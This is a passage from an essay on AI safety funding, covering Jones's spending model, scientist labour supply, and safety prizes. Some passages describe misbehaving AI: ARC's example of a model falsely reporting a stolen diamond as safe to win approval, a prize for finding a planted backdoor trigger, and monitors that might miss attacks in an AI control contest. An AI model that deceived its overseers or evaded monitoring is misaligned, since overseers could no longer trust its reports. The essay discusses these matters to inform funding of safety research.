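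The delay didn't affect the models already on sale, so Anthropic gave up part of its competitive position rather than current revenue. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33% to about 31%. That could cost billions of dollars if the prize is large enough, but an open-ended pause would cost far more.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to work that included alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. For research funding, this is the most informative part of the announcement, because it takes skilled labour directly from capabilities research. A safety share based only on computing power could miss most of this shift. It is unclear how much of the work is long-horizon, since preparing one particular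 model for January is closer to product safety.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. The company had joined the stock market only eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion. Investors may have thought that the delay would prevent a costly failure, or that six weeks made little difference. One day's price can't show which, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

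The delay is also relevant to risk compensation, because it shows a developer holding back. If better alignment methods had been ready in November, Anthropic might have trained the model on schedule, and some of the benefit of the research would have been faster development.

In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept up, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a law would reduce what Anthropic loses by holding back, because its competitors would have to hold back too. A company gives up much less by asking for such a law than by reassigning 100 of its engineers.

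## How much would be worth spending, and whether the field could use it

Laws that slowed every developer equally would give safety research more time, but they wouldn't determine how much of it to fund. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimated how much the United States should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone. Others have used this estimate to argue that safety research gets less than a thousandth of the money it should. A rival view is that the field already has about as much money as it can use, given its people and ideas.

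### Jones's calculation

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit, because people would pay that much only to eliminate the whole risk. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

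In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable half. These are assumptions, since nobody has measured how spending affects the risk. A country should keep spending until another dollar on safety does people no more good than another dollar of consumption. The best share of GDP to spend each year, s, then solves

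e^(10ks) = 10k × removable risk × value of life × (1 − s)²

Here k, which measures how effective the spending is, equals −ln(1 − 0.5), or 0.693. The removable risk is 0.5%. The value of life is 122 years of consumption. Jones gets this by dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000, then reducing the result because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because the model discounts the future by 1% a year. The last factor shrinks as spending rises, since people who have already given up a lot of consumption are less willing to give up more.

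With these numbers, the right-hand side is 4.23 × (1 − s)². If the country spends nothing, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar is worth spending. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when s is 15.8%. Spending that share every year for ten years lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

This baseline counts only people now alive. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers from wide ranges, again counting only people now alive. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the simulations, it was worth spending at least 1%, but in a third it was not worth spending anything.

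The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on how well spending works. If spending a year's GDP removed 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share would be 7.2%. At 16% it would be 1.7%, and at 15% it would be zero. The best share can also fall if spending is very effective, because less risk remains to remove. At 80%, it would be 12.5%.

The baseline result fails a simple check, however. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000. In return, the chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if the remaining life is worth $7.5 million. The formula appears to mix units. It credits the spending with ten years of risk reduction but charges for only one year of lost consumption. Dividing the value of life by ten corrects this, with large effects:

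| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Jones's formula, 1% risk | Corrected, 1% risk | Corrected, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0 | 8.8% of GDP |
| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0 | 8.3% of GDP |
| 30% | 13.6% of GDP | 0 | 1.5% of GDP |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0 | 0 |

Heavy spending can still be justified after the correction. Jones chose a cautious 1% risk, while the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 5% risk, the corrected baseline justifies spending 8.3% of GDP. At 1%, including the future generation would justify 2.7%. But the simulations use the uncorrected formula, so their 8.1% average is too high. A reader who assumes only a 1% risk and counts only people now alive can't rely on that average.

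Shares of GDP are also an awkward way to judge a field that spends a few billion dollars. At $7.5 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,550 trillion, so an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 2.55 million. Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion lowers it by only about one in nine million, because the curve assumes that small budgets reduce risk in proportion to what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve. The best available safety projects could easily do better than that, but they could also achieve nothing.

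### Objections from other economists

Growiec and Prettner reached a large figure with a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compared a future with risky AI to one in which people are certain of a good outcome but give up part of their consumption every year, forever. Even at the lowest estimates of the risk from AI experts, people would give up at least 10% of consumption. But that is what they would give up for a guarantee, which no research programme can offer, so the figure doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

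Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly more, but doubts that governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Her test is asteroid defence, another protection against a disaster that could kill everyone. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion of American spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies

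$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.74 million per life,

about a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. This is evidence of what governments are willing to pay, not of what protection is worth. Voters may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and other countries benefit from American asteroid defence without contributing. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because countries also profit from developing it.

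Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions the probabilities used for the risk. A government that doesn't trust any single estimate might plan for the worst plausible one, which could justify spending more than an average would. Lashkari also quotes critics who think the expert survey's questions encouraged alarm. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant future generations. That conclusion is easier to defend than a claim that spending should be an exact share of GDP.

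### The thousandfold claim

A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), turned Jones's results into a multiple of current spending. The post takes 1% to 8% of American GDP as the right amount, compares it with world spending on AI safety of "just over $100m" in 2024, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. The upper figure is inconsistent with the 8% estimate because it uses $1.5 trillion, which is about 5% of GDP. Using 8% would have given about 23,000.

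The $100 million figure matters more, and it probably comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which lists $111.2 million from outside funders in 2024. That total includes $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is $168 million, which includes security and fieldbuilding. The $111.2 million excludes safety research inside AI developers. For that, the overview gives a rough guess of another $32 million a year across four companies, calculated by multiplying the size of their safety teams by typical salaries and doubling the result to cover other costs. This method would miss most of the computing bill for an expensive experiment.

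Even so, 1% of American GDP in 2024 was about 1,400 times the $214 million of known outside funding, so the claim still holds after that correction. By 2026, funding had grown too much for it to hold. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's 1% as more than $310 billion a year, which is about 170 times the roughly $1.85 billion in outside commitments for 2026, a total based largely on figures from Manifund. Adding the estimated cost of Anthropic's internal safety computing lowers the multiple to between 110 and 135, without counting other developers.

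Most of the remaining shortfall depends on counting everything that reduces risk as research. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mainly lost economic activity, not spending on vaccines. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI improvement dramatically. That overstates the case, but the income lost by slowing down would use up much of any large mitigation budget. Lashkari points out that most mitigation proposals also affect how AI develops, and that investment in AI was only about 1% of American GDP when he wrote. If a tenth of Jones's $310 billion should go to research, the shortfall would be a factor of 11 to 13 rather than a thousand.

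Another objection, from a reader of the original post, is that charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000, one two-thousandth of $10 million. Jones compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, which is the right comparison for a government deciding how much to tax. But a philanthropist choosing between causes needs to know whether safety research does more good than malaria nets.

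### How hard it is to move scientists

A larger budget helps only if it leads to more research. If the same few people compete for it, most of the extra money may go into their salaries. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that government research spending had raised American scientists' pay, so standard estimates overstated the spending's effects by as much as 30% to 50%. For example, if a research budget rises by 50% and pay rises by 30%, the budget buys only about 15% more labour.

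New people can come from neighbouring fields, but persuading them to move may be expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, asked for work on a particular topic. Each competition offered about $2 million to $3 million. Myers compared the words in each announcement with scientists' earlier publications to measure how far they would have to change direction. Myers then used who applied, and for how much money, to estimate how much scientists disliked changing, adjusting for the number of competitors because more applicants lower each one's chance of a grant.

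Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation between projects, took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small shift. An example in the appendix of Myers's paper starts with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus.

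Money influenced whether scientists applied for grants much less than their familiarity with the topic did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that scientists would expect about $4 million in return for changing their work by 30%, more than any common NIH grant provides. He also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

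Targeted grants can still be worth funding despite these costs. The published paper found that more productive scientists applied for them, which may more than offset the extra expense. The costs may also be lower in AI safety. A biologist may need new equipment costing over $100,000 to change topics, while an engineer who trains language models can use the same skills and computers to study oversight. An employer can move people even more cheaply, as Anthropic did when it reassigned more than 100 technical staff in November 2026. A mathematician who has never trained a model may face costs closer to the biologist's.

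### People, pay and computing power

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 did other safety work, up from 100. The author acknowledged missing some organisations. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) also found few safety staff at developers, and suggested that everyone doing such work might fit on one transatlantic flight.

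The field's headcount grew by about 40% a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments grew sixfold in two years. In 2025, known outside funding was about $460,000 per person in the field. If headcount grew by another 40% in 2026, commitments would be about $1.2 million per person. The comparison is rough because some commitments cover several years and developers pay many of these people. But funding is clearly growing faster than staff, as we would expect if the main constraint were a shortage of people.

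The main constraint on the field has changed before. According to a 2023 account, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks had historically been limited more by a lack of opportunities than by a lack of money, but the funder thought those fields had since matured. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them. It also had too few staff to assess grants. The funder wants to recruit, which gives it a reason to make such statements, but they are also awkward for it because they could lead readers to ask why it is giving more.

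Safety organisations also compete with developers for staff. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would equal a fifth of that year's known outside funding for safety. Very few people receive such offers, and some people accept lower pay for work they consider important. Coefficient Giving nonetheless encourages the organisations it funds to budget for higher salaries, and wants to help staff at developers leave to start safety projects. Higher pay adds to safety research when it attracts capabilities researchers, but may add nothing when it goes to people already in the field.

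A shortage of researchers could itself result from market failure. If developers had little reason to pay for long-horizon research over the past decade, few people would have trained for it. More money would then look wasteful at first and become useful as more people trained. Whether the field is short of people or money matters mainly for deciding what to fund now, which would be training if people are scarce and larger project budgets if trained people lack work.

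Safety organisations can increase their spending on computing faster than their spending on staff. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found that Redwood Research's total expenses were 3.3 times its wage bill, compared with 1.6 times at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a more theoretical group. But safety organisations must buy computing in a tight market. Gan cites Anthropic's statement to investors that demand for computing has historically exceeded its available capacity, so a model of where extra safety computing should come from must include the loss to customers.

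AI agents that do research can turn that computing into labour. If safety research followed Tadepalli's formula for software progress, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, ten times as much AI labour would make it about 3.5 times as fast without any extra computing for experiments. But somebody has to check the results. If a researcher can properly review 100 results a year, a team of ten can review 1,000, and a budget that produces 10,000 would leave 9,000 unreviewed. Unless software can do the checking, as it can for formal proofs, experienced researchers may become scarcer as agents get cheaper.

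### The next dollar

The field's work can be enormously valuable in total even if the next dollar achieves very little. Suppose the first $2 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At Jones's value for American lives, that reduction is worth $255 billion, or about $128 per dollar spent. If the next $2 billion does a hundredth as much, it returns $1.28 per dollar and is barely worth spending. If the money only raises the pay of people who would have done the same work anyway, it returns nothing.

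A funder deciding whether to give more needs to know what the additional money would achieve. The large average return is weak evidence of that, and so is a long list of unfunded proposals, since many may be poor. Better evidence would come from comparing proposals just above and just below a funder's cut-off, as Myers did at the NIH, and checking years later what each group produced.

Sudden growth can lower the value of the next dollar even when the final budget is right. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, studied a multi-billion-dollar increase in the NIH budget and found that scientists published 14% fewer papers afterwards. He argues that the money drew them towards safer, more average projects. The working paper measures scientists' productivity, so total research may still have risen.

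Growing slowly also has a drawback if very capable AI is near. At 40% a year, the safety workforce would not quite triple in three years and would take almost seven to grow tenfold. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because the knowledge it produces reduces the danger in every later month. A funder could reasonably believe that the field should eventually receive ten times as much and still spend most of this year's increase on training researchers, then raise project budgets as those people become ready to lead projects.

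## Prizes

A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to choose a researcher in advance. The researchers carry the risk of failure instead of the funder, and they have to find the money to do the work.

### When to pay for results

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to get research done. The best choice depends on what the sponsor knows. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of this literature, calls this lesson more useful than any general ranking. Patents suit inventions whose value the inventors can judge better than the sponsor, because the reward depends on sales. Prizes suit problems where the sponsor knows what a solution is worth but researchers know more about their own costs and chances of success. If the sponsor also knows the researchers' costs and chances of success, a contract is better, because the sponsor can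 then decide how many teams work on the problem.

A prize can attract too many teams. Suppose that a solution is worth $10 million to the sponsor, and that any team can try to find one for $2 million, with a 30% chance of success. The first team adds $3 million of expected value, which is more than it costs. A second team is also worth its cost, because it raises the chance that at least one team succeeds from 30% to 51%, adding $2.1 million. A third would raise that chance only to 66%, adding about $1.5 million. But if the sponsor offers a $10 million prize, the third team will enter anyway, because each of the three can expect to win about $2.2 million. About $0.7 million of the third team's expected winnings is money the other two would otherwise have expected to win. A prize of between $7.8 million and $9.1 million would attract exactly two teams, but a sponsor who knew enough to calculate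 that range could hire two teams directly.

The opposite problem is that good teams may be unable to afford to enter. If five equally good teams compete for $10 million and one is sure to win, each has a one-in-five chance and should spend at most $2 million. Four of them will not get their money back. If the prize is three years away and the teams discount at 15% a year, that limit falls to $1.3 million. A large company can absorb the loss, but a university group without spare cash needs a backer, and a backer who put up $2 million would have to take the whole prize just to break even on average. Entering several contests reduces the risk, but a team that entered five like this one would still have a 33% chance of losing them all.

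For this reason, Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants in *AI safety prizes*. Delaney also warns that competitors have an incentive to hide early results and failed attempts, so several teams may pay to learn the same thing. Smaller prizes for partial results would reduce this waste if winners had to publish those results.

Delaney thinks prizes may particularly suit donors whose investments are growing quickly, because paying later could more than double what their money buys. A reader replied that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, £2 million next year is worth no more to a researcher than £1 million today. In the worked example, the firm discounted future money more heavily than the funder did, and the prize's expected cost was three times the grant's.

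A grant leaves the risk of failure with the funder, but researchers who want another grant still have a reason to do good work. Maurer and Scotchmer's *Procuring Knowledge* collects historical and modern examples and concludes that funding schemes can be compared only within a particular kind of research.

### Ploughs and spacecraft

Most arguments about prizes rely on a few famous cases. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses a much larger record from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held shows almost every year between 1839 and 1939. The Society announced its main prizes a year in advance, for inventions such as steam cultivators and machines that tie corn into sheaves. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and won 1,986 awards.

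The judges tested the machines hard, for example by running reapers on working farms at harvest time. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf binder because none of the entries worked well enough, and the next year they gave it to an improved American machine. These trials cost about £2,000 a year in the late 1870s. The Society then offered five to ten prizes a year, averaging about £50 each, so it probably spent at least four times as much on testing as on prize money.

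On average, the prize money covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even the winners lost money. But a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers. Doubling the number of cash prizes, without changing their average value, brought in 23% more entries. Raising the average value without adding prizes brought in slightly fewer. Each additional medal was associated with 12% more entries.

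Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals mattered more than money. The evidence is less clear for gold medals than for awards in general, because the Society often offered gold medals and extra cash for the same kinds of machine. In some calculations, the gold medal's effect on entries was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the cash.

More entries need not mean more invention, so they also counted patents. From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed three-year schedule, regardless of recent inventions. It therefore wasn't choosing fields where inventors were already busy, which would have made prizes look more effective than they were. In those years, an extra medal raised the number of patents in its category by about 8%, while doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1%. An extra medal raised the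 number of patents valuable enough for their owners to pay £50 to renew them by 18%, though this estimate was sensitive to adjusting for prize money.

Over the whole century, prizes had no detectable effect on patents. This is awkward because, if the Society had favoured busy fields, these estimates should have been too high. Prizes may have worked better under the rotation because inventors had more notice, but that favourable result rests on only 16 shows.

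Prizes may have led to additional inventions or merely moved inventors from one kind of machine to another. Among inventors who competed or patented repeatedly, the prizes had no detectable effect on the odds of switching categories. Patents also increased among people who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prize list which machines farmers wanted. In the working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that switching could not explain the increase in invention, but in the version published in 2012 they said that switching explained part of the increase. Some inventors may also have held back finished work until its category was next eligible for a prize.

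Modern technology prizes can bring in far more private money than they pay out. The X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks, and paid it in 2004. The 26 competing teams spent more than $100 million, according to Brunt and colleagues, or an average of nearly $4 million each. If every team had an equal chance of winning, the prize alone would have justified spending only about $385,000 per team. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, reportedly spent more than $20 million on the winning craft.

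The prize money therefore can't explain most of the spending. Some teams wanted fame or a future business in space tourism, and some might have built spacecraft without a prize, so the $100 million doesn't measure what the prize added. In both cases, a winner could go on to sell the machines. A theorem about overseeing AI systems has no customers, so recognition from a safety prize mainly helps winners get jobs, collaborators and grants.

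### What earlier AI safety prizes bought

Three contests in AI safety have published their results in some detail.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money paid | Money paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | about $1,390 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 prizes | $55,000 | about $560 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | nearly 100 | 8 prizes | $250,000 | just over $2,500 |

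The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report honestly the information it contains. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and learns to predict what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the model may contain the information that the diamond is gone and still report that it is safe, because a person watching the camera would approve that answer. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC asked for training methods that would produce the honest answer even in the worst case.

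ARC judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which a model trained as proposed would give a wrong answer even though it had the information to give the right one. Not finding a counterexample doesn't prove that a proposal works, so the contest paid for promising ideas rather than for a solution. Prizes ranged from $5,000 to $20,000, with $1,000 for honourable mentions.

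According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, several entries included ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Economists warn about this kind of duplication, though here the entrants mostly repeated the sponsor's earlier thinking. If the average entry took 40 hours, ARC paid about $35 an hour, which is cheap for research but less so when much of it repeats earlier work.

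ARC's next major paper on the problem was its own *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about estimating quantities without a proof. The contest's clearest direct result was identifying people. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, spent $72,000 on a research and networking retreat for the winners, about a quarter as much as the contest paid out (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*).

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger. Larger models usually do better, so an exception could reveal training that encourages harmful behaviour. The organisers and anonymous reviewers chose the winners and tested entries on several series of models, including some withheld from entrants. They also paid people to confirm that humans found the tasks easy. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 99 submissions over two rounds, while the announcement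 of the winners gives "over 80 unique submissions".

The Inverse Scaling Prize's organisers offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. They paid only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each because, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, they found no robust, major problem with long-term relevance that deserved the grand prize. A grantmaker who had paid out the full amount in advance could not have recovered the other $195,000.

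In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet. The correct answer depended on the odds, but larger models increasingly answered according to whether the bet had paid off. OpenAI used this task in its 2023 report on GPT-4 to show that some abilities are hard to predict, because GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well. A Google team had already reported reversals on other winning tasks in a larger model, although the organisers objected that the team had made some of the tasks easier, for instance by adding a worked example.

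The contest produced tests that leading developers used, which is more than most research achieves. But at least some of the trends it rewarded did not last, and critics had pointed out that the first winning tasks revealed gaps in the models' abilities rather than bad aims. A task could meet the contest's target because the larger models of 2022 did worse on it, even if it did not identify a lasting danger.

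SafeBench awarded prizes for benchmarks that measure or help to reduce risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, a panel judged how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. Three entries won $50,000 each, and five others shared $100,000.

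Cybench, one of the $50,000 winners, tests whether a model can solve problems from hacking competitions. Government AI safety institutes in America and Britain used it when they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, so the judges had good evidence that it was useful. CAIS announced the winners months later, in 2025, so the award can't have caused that use. The contest opened before Cybench came out, so Cybench's creators may have had the prize in mind, but they also had the ordinary academic reasons to build a popular benchmark.

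Judges in other contests have also given few large awards. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for new ideas on two alignment problems. The organisers received 118 submissions, and the largest prize they paid was $16,000. Perhaps nobody produced exceptional work, or perhaps people capable of it chose not to risk months of unpaid time on the judges' opinion.

Large contests are also hard to judge consistently. Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, received 234 entries for a three-day contest on AI incidents in September 2026, and suggested that judges spend 20 to 30 minutes on each. Reading every entry once at that speed would take 78 to 117 hours. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight of the entries. Schipper checked his scores with a script and found that his standard had slipped by three quarters of a level. When the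 prize pot is fixed, a slip of that size could change who gets paid.

### Prizes on offer in 2026

The largest safety prize now open pays for inspections rather than research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival developers help check one another's security before they release a model. The inspections would look for dangers such as stolen models or AI systems that break out of their test environments. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, will contribute at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more at a rate of $1 for every $2 from other funders, so the prize can reach $20 million only if others put in $10 million.

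According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026), each inspection needs three parties. An independent, non-governmental auditor starts the inspection and is responsible for it. A rival developer works for the auditor as a contractor, supplying experts, computing power and AI. The developer under inspection must agree to it. The prize has no deadline. The fund will also consider grants for planned inspections, so an auditor need not pay for all the preparation in the hope of winning.

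The prize money could make a great difference to an auditor but hardly any to a developer. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $20 million of revenue in less than three hours. A developer would need other reasons to agree, such as gaining customers' trust or learning whether a rival is as careful as it says.

The Corrigibility Research Fund is much smaller. An AI system is corrigible if it doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. The fund planned to award at least $200,000 in 2026, about half in ordinary grants and half as retroactive prizes for work already done. Nobody has to apply for a prize, because the fund's manager, Max Harms, looks for good work on research forums and elsewhere. By 1 November the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, and it hoped to pay more than $60,000 in December.

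Retroactive payment lets a funder reward useful work without specifying it in advance. ARC could ask for training methods because it already had a problem in mind. A funder who wants progress on corrigibility may not know whether the most useful result this year will be a theorem, an experiment or a convincing argument that the whole approach is mistaken. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* also allows for that last possibility, and Harms has already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility.

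Researchers then have to predict what a single judge will value, because there is no written test. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) gives them some guidance. It welcomes both theory and experiments, but warns against theory too esoteric to interest someone like Joe Carlsmith and against ideas that don't fit current machine learning.

Paying for past work can encourage new research only by persuading people that similar work will earn money in future. The July prizes probably went mostly to research that people had done before they knew about the fund, so any research the fund adds will come from researchers who now expect more prizes. They have to trust that somebody will pay, but the fund warns that its long-term existence is "not guaranteed".

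Competitors would have reason to be cautious about whether a prize will be paid. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on AI, and its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt two months later. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize announced only in March 2023, five months after their deadline, that Open Philanthropy had funded the prize money. Governments can also pay late. Brunt and colleagues note that Britain offered £20,000 in 1714 for an instrument to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but some of the money reached him only in 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Delaney recommends holding prize money with a reputable organisation that is very unlikely to go bankrupt.

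Impact certificates are meant to help researchers who can't wait for a retroactive prize. A researcher sells an investor the right to some or all of any future prize and uses the money to do the work. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of winning $50,000 in two years. An investor who discounts at 15% a year would pay about $15,100 for the whole prize. If the investor sees only a 70% chance that the funder will still be paying prizes by then, the price falls to about $10,600. The certificate moves the risk to someone better able to bear it, but it still depends on a trustworthy funder. The Corrigibility Research Fund says it would like to see such partnerships between researchers and investors.

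For long-horizon research, the judges also need to wait long enough. A prize awarded in December for work done that year can reward an elegant argument before anyone knows whether it helps with later models. The fund partly addresses this by allowing the same work to win again in future years. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a more systematic version, in which a new jury would reconsider each year's contributions every year for the next ten years and award $10 million each time. Covering ten years of work would take 100 awards and cost $1 billion, with the last payment in year 20. A result that looked minor at first could still win nine later awards, but its author would have to wait for the money or find an investor.

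### Problems with a checkable answer

Delaney thinks the most promising subject for a prize with a fixed target is hardware that verifies how people use AI chips. One example is a device that would let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A sponsor could specify the device's cost and performance, then hire engineers to try to defeat it. Delaney suggests paying for a working prototype or promising to buy a set number of devices. IFP has also recommended prizes for verification technology, which philanthropists would fund and a consortium of government and industry would run.

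Mathematical proofs are even easier to check. A funder could offer money for a proof that debate still works under weaker assumptions than optimal play. The hard part would be writing the statement to be proved. If the funder's definition of a debater left out some way that real models cheat, an entrant could prove the theorem and win the prize without solving the practical problem.

Some experimental problems have a hidden answer that the sponsor already knows. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the secret trigger in a model they had trained to misbehave. Judges could easily tell whether an entrant had found it. But a planted trigger may be easier to find than a fault that arises by accident in training, and no sponsor knows those faults in advance.

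In autumn 2026, Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* tested something closer to the early measures that long-horizon research needs. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a given question correctly. The organisers scored the predictions with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A program that gives an 80% chance of a correct answer scores 0.04 if the answer is correct and 0.64 if it is wrong.

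The organisers tested the programs on unreleased answers, so entrants couldn't memorise them. They also required the ten best teams to publish their code, which limits the secrecy that contests encourage. The advertised rewards were a chance to present the work and authorship of the resulting paper, like the Agricultural Society's medals. Submissions closed on 30 November. A good score would show that a program can predict performance on that kind of question, but not that it can predict how a model will behave when it has a reason to deceive its testers.

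Delaney places AI control, the study of how to use untrustworthy models safely, between hardware and alignment. A sponsor could offer a prize for a weak model that monitors a stronger one and flags harmful actions within a limited computing budget. But if the score counted only the harmful actions caught, a monitor that flagged everything would win. The sponsor would also have to limit false alarms, and even a strict-sounding limit may not be enough. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would waste a reviewer's time.

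A tighter limit would fix that fault, but the winning monitor might still detect only the kinds of attack in the test. A sponsor could make this less likely by keeping some attacks secret and paying a second set of teams to invent new ones after the monitors are final. These measures would make the contest more expensive to judge, as the Agricultural Society's field trials were, and couldn't guarantee that the monitor would work against a much more capable model.

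Delaney is pessimistic about writing a precise target for alignment itself. One alternative is a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that a diverse panel of safety researchers would award only if they agreed with great confidence that somebody had solved the problem. Delaney doubts that a single final prize is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps. The prize would also pay too late to support the people taking the early steps, and if the panel were wrong, the prize would reward a method that only looked safe.

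## Advance commitments

An advance market commitment is a funder's promise, made before a product exists, to buy it or subsidize its purchase. This pays for use, whereas even a successful prize may produce only a prototype that nobody manufactures, installs or maintains. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect people in countries with little money to spend on drugs.

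### How a commitment works

A vaccine commitment first specifies how safe and effective the vaccine must be and which strains it must cover. An independent committee decides whether a product meets the specification. Countries that want the vaccine then pay a small part of the price, and donors add a top-up for each dose until their fund runs out. In return, the firm agrees to cap its price close to the cost of production, even after the top-ups end. The firm therefore gets a reward without having to exclude poor customers, and Arrow saw such exclusion as the drawback of patents.

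The committee must not raise the standard after firms have invested. *Pulling on AI safety with money* (2026), an essay in favour of paying for results, describes an XPRIZE contest whose organisers added rules partway through. Several teams met the written criteria, but the judges withheld the grand prize.

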